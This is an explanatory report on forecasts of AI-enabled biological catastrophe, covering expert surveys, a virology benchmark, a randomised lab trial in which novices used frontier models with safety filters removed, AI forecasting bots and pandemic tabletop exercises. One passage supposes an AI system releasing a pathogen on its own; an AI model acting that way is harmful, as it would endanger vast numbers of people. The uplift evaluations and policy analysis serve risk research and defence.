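From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked about biological catastrophe on a much longer timescale. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 14 specialists in biological risk, made forecasts, shared their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams, presents the results and the participants' reasoning. In the table, "catastrophe" means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

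| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median biological risk expert |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of people in five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people in five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
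| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agree about natural catastrophes, but their estimates of extinction from an engineered pathogen differ by a factor of 100. The superforecasters thought natural and engineered catastrophes about equally likely, which favours defences that work against both. The experts thought engineered catastrophes more than three times as likely as natural ones.

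The organisers kept the catastrophe and extinction questions out of the main tournament because written reasoning about them might have given someone ideas for causing such an event. Participants answered them privately before and after the tournament. The figures in the last four rows come from the second survey, which only seven of the fourteen biological risk experts completed, so one changed answer could have moved the median a good deal. Eight of the original fourteen were graduate students. In reply to a reader's question, the organisers said they had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, so their experts were probably more worried than most people in health security.

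Participants could start from the history of natural epidemics. Most teams put the annual chance of a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity within a five-year period at 0.3% to 0.35%, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The median forecasts are far lower because forecasters expected modern medicine and disease surveillance to help. Teams disagreed about which centuries to include and how far to trust old death counts.

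Forecasters had much less evidence about biological weapons. They disagreed over whether to count suspected attacks, failed attempts or only confirmed successes. Most counted only successes, so the historical rate was zero for most questions. Those who expected few attacks pointed out that a pathogen is hard to aim and costly to develop, and that many other weapons are available. Others answered that an indiscriminate weapon might suit a state without nuclear arms or a group that wanted to kill everyone. Several thought that making a dangerous pathogen would be easier than defending against one.

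The experts were more worried about a catastrophe than the superforecasters were, yet they forecast fewer very large attacks. They expected 3.4 biological attacks with over 1,000 deaths by 2050, against two for the superforecasters. But the median expert expected no attack with over 100,000 deaths in that period, while the superforecasters' median forecasts were 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by others. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route to disaster, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. The experts could also have placed most of the danger after 2050.

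Williams also identified a weakness in the design. Forecasters had to guess which policies governments would adopt and include that guess in a single estimate, so the estimates didn't show the effect of any particular policy. She suggested that future studies ask for forecasts under different policies, as the 2025 study did.

### Newer surveys and different questions

Several later surveys give much higher numbers than 0.3%, mainly because their questions differ. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reports an October 2025 crowd forecast of a 7% chance that bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030. That question covers epidemics in animals and plants as well as people.

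*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts on 24 kinds of risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 above 10%, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it. This estimate is a poor guide to the chance of an epidemic, because it covers cyberattacks and every kind of weapon, and "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible damage on a similar scale.

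Converting the answers to yearly rates, as though the risk were spread evenly over each period, makes them easier to compare.

| Source | Event | Forecast | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% in 2028 | 0.3% |
| Williams, 2022 superforecasters | Biological attacks, over 100,000 deaths each | 0.19 expected by 2050 | 0.7% |
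| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Bioengineered epidemic in people, animals or plants | 7% before 2030 | 1.7% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | Above 10% in five years | Above 2.1% |

The rates differ by a factor of seven, but they come from different respondents and cover different periods and kinds of harm. The researchers also combined the answers in different ways, so the gap does not measure how much expert concern has grown. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in their definitions of severity could move a risk across the 10% line.

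The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran in May and June 2026 and covered AI in general. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt, which is also Toner's worry about short buffers. Pathogens are only one possible cause, so the survey's results cannot be used to update the biological estimates.

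The same survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Although similar to the event in the question, the suspension did not count because the models had already been released. Someone who had correctly predicted that a government would intervene could therefore still have lost points.

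### Rare events and wide disagreement

Forecasts of a rare epidemic can't be scored within a few months, as daily weather forecasts can. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, the chance of fifty years without such an epidemic would be 86%, and if it were 1.5%, the chance would still be 47%. Fifty years without one would therefore favour the lower figure by less than two to one. Computer security experts can check their guesses against decades of recorded attacks, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biology has no such record, so panels have to reason about attacks that have never taken place.

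One way to judge long-term forecasts is to check whether people who do well on short-term questions hold particular views about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* does this using the 38 of 172 questions from the 2022 tournament that had known answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophe, so short-term accuracy gives no reason to trust the less worried group over the more worried one. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change. The rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. It would also do well at forecasting catastrophes until the year one happened.

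The other substitute is a score for how well people predict one another's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters who did this best put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% for those who did it worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This could mean that the people who best understand the other side's arguments are less afraid, but the score may also favor people with average views. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which is a better guide when their own views are close to the average, so a lone pessimist who is right about the world would still score badly.

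Medians also don't show how far apart the answers are. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap around a median of 0.3%. Righetti had six experts and five superforecasters review his model, and some of their 90% ranges for the same quantity did not overlap. On whether a design capable of starting an epidemic already exists, the answers fell into two clusters, near yes and near no, so a median between them may describe a view that hardly anyone holds.

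The choice of average can matter for policy too. Suppose five forecasters give 0.005%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%. A planner who wants to know the expected number of deaths has some reason to use the mean, but then the highest forecast largely determines the budget. The median would be the same if that forecaster had said 1% instead of 10%, however good their reasons for the higher number.

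A forecast of whether deaths will exceed 100,000 also doesn't show how high they might go. Most of the severity estimates that Righetti compares imply an average of between one million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding the small chance of epidemics that kill over 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Critics of forecasting tournaments have long made this point. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors, expresses doubt that better estimates of such probabilities help anyone who has to deal with extreme events, and notes that the hedge funds with the best records proved the most vulnerable in 2008. Tetlock is also a co-author of the 2025 study.

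That criticism makes the 0.3% a less reliable measure of how much damage to expect. It has less effect on the comparison between a world with safeguards and one without, because many errors in an expert's baseline carry over into both. An expert whose probabilities are all ten times too high can still be right that the safeguards would remove two-thirds of the risk. However, misjudging how attackers get their materials will also make the estimated reduction wrong.

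Better panels are hard to assemble because few people understand both AI and the field it might disrupt, and careful surveys are expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that some workshop participants wanted to test AI models as stand-ins for human experts, though others worried that nobody had yet shown that the method works. Forecasters can also practise on events that happen often enough for their forecasts to be scored. *Join our next forecasting round* announces Outbreak Open, a July 2026 tournament that asks for numerical forecasts of things that biosecurity specialists often predict but seldom check, such as whether an outbreak will cross a border or how fast cases will rise. Skill at those questions would be useful in a real outbreak, but it would not settle whether the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is nearer 0.005% or 1%.

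The conditions in the 2025 study are much easier to check than the epidemic forecasts. Researchers can give an AI model the same test as a team of virologists, or count how many novices complete a laboratory task with its help, and compare the results with what the forecasters expected.

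## Forecasts checked against tests and laboratory trials

Two forecasts about AI and biology can now be checked. AI passed a written test years before most forecasters expected, but it helped novices with practical laboratory work much less than most expected.

### The virology test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions. OpenAI's o3, the best model of early 2025, did better than 94% of the virologists tested on questions in their own specialities. By April 2025 it had also matched the best of five teams of virologists, a milestone that most respondents in the July 2025 forecasting study had not expected until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI had probably also reached another of the study's milestones, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

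Most experts had forecast that the study's milestones would be reached between 2030 and 2040. The capability arrived more than four years earlier than the typical forecast, so a government that had planned around that forecast would have had no warning.

Scores have kept rising. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published by the Hindustan Times in May 2026, reports that the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

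### A trial with 153 novices

A model's high score on questions about failed experiments does not show that a beginner using it could carry out an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this directly. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

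The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The trial randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, so the trial measured how much they could help rather than how well they refuse. All participants had four hours of training in using AI, then up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

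The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out the method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment. The five tasks used low-risk materials and stood in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three tasks in the core sequence. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

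| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the difference between the groups came close to statistical significance only on that task. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. Of those people, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without.

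### What nine successes can rule out

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the group's success rate would have been 7.8% and AI would have appeared to help.

Hong and colleagues report that novices with AI succeeded at 0.79 times the rate of those without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half, but not with a fivefold gain. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but the interval is too wide to be good evidence that they made no difference.

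The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the rate they saw was much lower. At that rate, the trial's statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect, was only 36% if AI doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% of people succeeding to about 12%. If AI tripled the odds, the power was 73%.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less trustworthy than a measure fixed in advance. The result still fits the pattern across the separate tasks, and a modest gain is the most likely interpretation.

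The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, and they never had to join the tasks into one project, so an untrained person working alone would find a real attack harder. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, might have some training, and could learn to use the AI better. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and whose staff helped run the trial, warns that such trials may underestimate real-world capability because they measure the model and the user's skill with it together. Four in ten participants never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could read images.

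### The forecasts

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its result. Parry and colleagues report that nearly every group overestimated how well the novices would do, with or without AI.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
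| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert's forecast fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups are small, so the differences could be partly chance, but the order held in more than three-quarters of the simulated samples that the institute drew from the answers. Virologists may have overestimated beginners because they have forgotten how hard the basics were.

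Virologists were furthest from the true success rates, yet they expected the smallest relative gain from AI. Their ratio of 1.3, in the last column, is the closest to the 1.4 in the combined analysis. The superforecasters better predicted how badly novices would do, but still thought AI would double novices' chances. These are ratios of group medians, so they only roughly describe what individuals believed.

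The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. Four of the 77 people in that group did, which implies a true rate between about 1% and 13%, so the forecast was clearly too high. The forecast that AI would roughly double the success rate was probably wrong too, but the trial does not rule it out, because a doubling lies inside the confidence interval.

### How far the result moved estimates of risk

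Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the result and again estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately started lower, at 0.18%, and went down to 0.10%.

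This was a small change for such a surprising result. Respondents lowered their forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus much more than their forecasts of an outbreak, which makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs. Their estimates also moved closer together, but this may have happened because they saw one another's forecasts rather than because the evidence persuaded them.

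Parry and colleagues also asked what a different result would have meant. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of the AI group succeeded against 5% of the internet group, the median estimate of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. At Luca Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the extra 0.4 percentage points would mean about 10,000 more expected deaths a year. If half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks, the median estimate would be 1.3%, slightly below the July 2025 panel's estimate for success on the written virology test. That panel had also rated success on a written test slightly more worrying than practical success.

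After seeing the result, respondents expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts assume slow progress, which there is now some reason to doubt.

### Why the AI helped so little

Some people concluded from the trial that biology depends on hands-on tacit knowledge, so better chatbots will change little. Others concluded that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. If the others are right, the trial is much less reassuring, because models improve.

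Some of the trial's evidence supports the first. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI group lost confidence in AI's usefulness, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier AI users did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

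In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published evidence for the second in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on a step in the DNA assembly task that requires no manual skill: choosing materials and a method at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached that step as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so hands-on work looked like the bottleneck.

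The notebooks show that many participants had ordered several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on work was therefore up to 41%, rather than 21%, and bad advice from the AI accounted for part of the failure. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

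If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group against 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly were probably more careful or able than the rest, and some of those who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway. The next core task, which only 18% of the AI group passed, would also have stopped most of them.

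Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. Nobody can confirm that from old transcripts, because a person still has to receive a correct answer, understand it and act on it. But the improvement in the models makes the 7% forecast for a 2026 repeat look low.

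Other SecureBio researchers dispute that practical skill is much of a barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers both skills that people can learn in days or weeks, such as handling liquids and keeping things sterile, and judgement that takes an expert years to acquire. American universities alone awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so basic competence is common. The trial partly supports their argument. Its designers had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, but 55% of the internet group managed it. The other two core tasks proved harder than the designers had expected, and fewer than one in five people in either group passed them.

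### Planning and laboratory work in newer studies

Other studies published in 2026 show the same divide between computer-based and hands-on work. Chan and colleagues compare the Active Site result with the fourfold gain in accuracy that novices got from AI on computer-based tasks, and conclude that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

Even on computer-based tasks, people do not get the full benefit of a model. In a study by the research division of Scale AI, novices who took the virology test with AI help scored 28%, above the specialists' 22% but only about half of what the latest models score alone. Some of that gap exists because the latest models are newer than the ones the novices used. Much of the rest probably comes from novices asking poor questions or overruling good answers. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training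 may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask more precise questions and spot mistakes.

Tests of specialists support the same conclusion. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates who planned virus-related work with its models scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. Even the best of their plans was not fully workable.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that trained scientists use AI a great deal but report less help from it in the laboratory. The largest remaining gap in the evidence is the lack of a controlled laboratory trial with experienced people. METR thinks such trials are essential but much harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are hard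 to recruit and success at a new design is hard to define.

### Slow on tests, fast on practical skill

One panel of forecasters expected too little of AI on tests, and a different panel expected too much of it in the laboratory. Each made only one checkable prediction of this kind, so the two misses cannot establish a general bias. Still, one mistake could explain both. People may treat test scores and practical help as nearly the same thing, although test scores have been rising much faster. Someone who learned in 2025 that AI had outscored the virologists would naturally have expected it to be a good teacher, and the designers of the trial expected even more of it than the panel did.

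Forecasts of test scores came too late to give governments useful warning. A government that had reacted to the scores would have had warning of practical uplift, but might have spent money countering a danger that was further off than it seemed. Acting too early does less harm if the money goes to defences that also work against natural outbreaks, and more if it leads to years of tight controls on useful software.

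Frequent trials would correct both errors, but they take time. METR reports that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. Four leading models came out during the trial. Its results appeared in February 2026, six months after the final session. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by three or four months, so a trial with the same delay would report dangerous uplift after equally capable models had become free to download.

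Money is less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for another leading biology benchmark. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and having people register predictions beforehand. It also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters take months to develop. That schedule works only for models whose makers can tighten the safeguards later, so it does not work for open-weight releases.

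### How to score a forecast

Judging a forecaster takes many questions, because one event can't show whether "80% likely" was a good estimate. The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose three people each forecast the same ten events, of which eight happen.

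| Forecast for every event | Score when it happens | Score when it does not | Average over ten events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The events happened 80% of the time, so the forecaster who said 80% scored better than the one who was always certain. The second forecaster was right more often than not, but squaring the errors penalizes confident misses heavily.

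The same rule barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. Suppose the true yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.3%, and one person forecasts 0.3% while another forecasts 1.5%. The first person's score will be better by an average of 0.000144 a year, while the gap between 80% and 50% in the table is 0.09, or 625 times as large. A forecaster could be wrong by a factor of five about something that could kill millions, and centuries of scores would hardly show the error.

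Some tournaments score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability instead, which penalizes a near-zero forecast much more if the event happens. On a scale that multiplies the logarithm by 100, the person who said 0.3% would gain about 1.2 points on the other forecaster in each quiet year and lose 161 in the year of an epidemic. The steady advantage of a low forecast is therefore little evidence that it is right.

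### How good AI forecasters have become

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants on a forecasting website, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

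Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters directly with a team of the ten best bots, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores over two years. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
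| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, giving the right answer a probability of 61% instead of 50% adds roughly 20 points, while giving it 50.1% instead of 50% adds a quarter of a point. The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so choosing the bots well also matters.

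*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a bot can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. The bot can therefore base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies, where a human expert would have to rely on judgement. The article also finds that bots sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

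### From frequent questions to catastrophes

That advantage shrinks when there are no historical frequencies to look up. Metaculus questions are about elections, company results or new laws, which resemble many past events, but an AI-assisted attack that starts a pandemic has no precedent. Developers also improve their bots by repeatedly testing their predictions of past events using only information available beforehand, which they can't do for a kind of event that has never happened.

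Policymakers also need answers to conditional questions, such as how much the risk would fall if a health ministry required checks on synthetic DNA. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions around November 2025 and found it significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts there expect gradual improvement, but still think AI is behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

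Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a ministry about the effect of a policy. A country may adopt DNA screening because it has just discovered a plot, so a forecaster might correctly give a higher chance of an attack in a country with screening than in one without, even though screening makes attacks less likely. To learn the effect of screening alone, the ministry has to specify in the question that the country adopts it for reasons unrelated to the threat.

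AI forecasters could be more useful on the steps that lead up to a catastrophe. For a few dollars, an agency could ask many of them when an open-weight model will match a given score, or what share of novices will complete the core tasks in the next trial. The answers would come within months, so the agency would learn which forecasters to trust on biology. It would still have to decide how to act on the forecasts, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that this may now be harder than producing accurate ones.

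## Tabletop exercises on AI-enabled pandemics

Officials can rehearse the decisions that a forecast calls for. In a tabletop exercise, participants hear about an invented crisis and talk through what they would do, without moving people or supplies. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a version called "The Day After", which researchers first used to study nuclear proliferation and then cyberattacks. Since 2024, organisers have run several exercises in which someone uses AI to make a virus that causes a pandemic.

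### How organisers build an exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains how RAND runs its current series of tabletop exercises. The paper's scenario concerns AI agents that attack infrastructure, but a later one in the series concerns a pandemic.

A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each speaks for a department without having to imitate its head, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

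The story unfolds in turns, which other organisers call moves. In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on incomplete intelligence reports, and the group agrees on advice for the president. The second turn is set later, when the crisis has usually got worse and new facts may show that the earlier advice was wrong. The facilitator then asks participants what they would have done differently. Some sessions end with "backcasting", in which the group works backwards from the crisis to identify what a government could have done to prevent it.

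Note-takers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts compare notes from several sessions and write an after-action report. They look for the judgements that participants' advice depended on, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the plans, or playbooks, they wished had been written beforehand. According to Girven, one of the researchers behind the series, the goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

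### The Munich exercise

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) reports on it. The 14 participants included the chair of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, and the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute. Others worked on AI, counterterrorism or public health.

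In the story, an extremist group with trained scientists uses biological design tools to make a virus and releases it in the fictional country of Ankovia.

| Date in the story | Cases | Deaths | What participants learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | The virus has reached 13 countries and shows signs of engineering |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | Investigators identify the group and confirm that it used AI tools |
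| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | Distribution of a vaccine begins |

In the third move, participants acted as members of an international commission of inquiry. The organisers gave them six ways to prevent the misuse of design tools and asked how effective and feasible each would be, and how much it would hold back useful science. They then recommended adopting, rejecting or further exploring each one.

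| Measure | How participants rated it |
|---|---|
| Managed access, in which developers check users and their purposes | Most promising: moderately to highly effective, feasible and unlikely to hold back science if done well |
| Incentives, such as research grants that require good biosecurity | Well supported, especially within one country |
| Screening built into the tools, which checks their designs for danger | Medium to high effectiveness, but medium feasibility because the technology is immature |
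| Codes of conduct and other voluntary norms | Easy to introduce, but doubtful against a determined attacker |
| Legal penalties and sanctions | Sharply divided; some thought they would work only within one country |
| Controls on the data used to train design tools | Least supported: low feasibility and possible damage to science |

One participant said that the current tools for built-in screening "aren't very good", and several worried that codes of conduct could become "security theater". Managed access appealed partly because it might preserve most of the benefits of open sharing, which academics use to make their tools easy to obtain, check and maintain. Participants also wanted researchers from poorer countries to have access. They did not test whether managed access can work for tools that people have already downloaded, which is a serious limit because many leading design tools are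 open source.

Participants gave data controls a low rating largely because so much biological data is already public. However, the organisers had defined the measure to cover only data that was not yet public or not yet produced, which participants hardly discussed. They therefore mostly rejected a broader policy than the one proposed.

None of the participants favoured a "wait and see" approach, but they warned that blanket restrictions could miss the main risks while blocking useful research, and that hasty measures could create a false sense of security. They wanted controls at the steps an attacker would find hardest to avoid, such as the point where a digital design becomes physical DNA. They thought neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the World Health Organization (WHO) had the technical expertise to keep up with AI. Few wanted a new treaty system, though, and participants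 preferred an international forum where governments and experts could agree on warning signs.

Participants disagreed about who would gain most from AI. One argued that states need it less because they already have the expertise to make biological weapons. Another thought AI would help terrorists more with attack and states more with defence, since states can use it for disease monitoring and vaccine design. On that view, AI increases the number of possible attackers but also makes governments better at responding, which strengthens the case for both preparation and restriction.

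The Munich exercise does not support the idea that restriction is obsolete, since participants rated managed access, a form of restriction, highest of the six options. But all six were ways to prevent misuse, not response measures such as vaccine factories or mask stockpiles, so the ratings cannot show whether participants would rather spend money on safeguards or on response.

### RAND's Viral Uplift series

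RAND used a different scenario, in which an accidentally released AI-generated virus causes a global pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject experts.

Participants' recommendations depended on how they answered four questions, and the answers lead to quite different policies.

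One question was whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If it mainly speeds up work that a trained team could already do, intelligence agencies can keep watching the states and groups that worry them now. If it enables people who could never do this work before, there may be far too many possible attackers to watch. The Active Site trial cannot settle the question because it tested only novices, and trained people matter more when the threat comes from states and organised groups.

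Participants also had to judge whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors. This is how an official would face the disagreement between Toner and the supporters of nonproliferation. While they last, restrictions on models work against attackers nobody has identified, whereas going after particular groups works whatever software they use, provided someone finds them in time. RAND's scenario may have favoured the second approach, because the officials in it already know that several groups are racing to get the weapon. A scenario with a lone attacker whom no agency had noticed would make a stronger case for restricting the models.

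The other two questions concerned escalation and how to balance security against scientific and commercial progress. On escalation, participants had to decide what a rival would have to do before the United States threatened it or used force, and what threats would deter it. Deterrence does little to prevent an accident, since nobody chose to release the virus, although it might discourage others from joining the race. Balancing security against progress is especially hard during a pandemic, when tight controls on biological AI could slow vaccine design.

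Despite these disagreements, participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. One likely reason is that early warning is useful whatever the answers to the four questions are. Officials need to know about an outbreak whether it began with an accident, a terrorist or a state, and whether or not AI companies restrict their models. Smith and colleagues report that participants in the cyberattack scenario also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would be worth taking whoever was responsible.

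The scenario may also have led participants to focus on detection, because restricting a model cannot stop a pandemic once the virus it produced is spreading. Shenk and colleagues also list monitoring the spread of dangerous technology and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence work as capabilities that would help with prevention. Participants did not treat surveillance as a substitute for keeping weapons out of the wrong hands.

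### A simulation that changed its question

An earlier exercise shows the same effect within a single session. In February 2024, FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine's publisher, ran a simulation with CEPI alongside the Munich Security Conference. FP Analytics' *Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics* (2024) describes how 24 senior figures, working in pairs, played governments, international bodies and industry groups.

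The first move described a new respiratory disease that killed a fifth of those infected and caused severe shortages. Participants talked mainly about response. The team playing the Africa Centres for Disease Control had too few respirators, the team playing India had too few vaccines, and the teams playing the WHO and a coalition of AI companies worked together to counter false rumours about AI-designed vaccines. Several teams took up the goal CEPI promotes of having a vaccine ready within 100 days.

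In the second move, a terrorist group claimed responsibility, and intelligence agencies found that the group had used AI tools. Participants turned to security, with the teams playing the United States and the European Union calling for stricter laboratory standards. The team playing the UN's disarmament office started an investigation but warned that it would be hard to prove who was responsible. Afterwards, participants said that screening orders for synthetic DNA was urgent.

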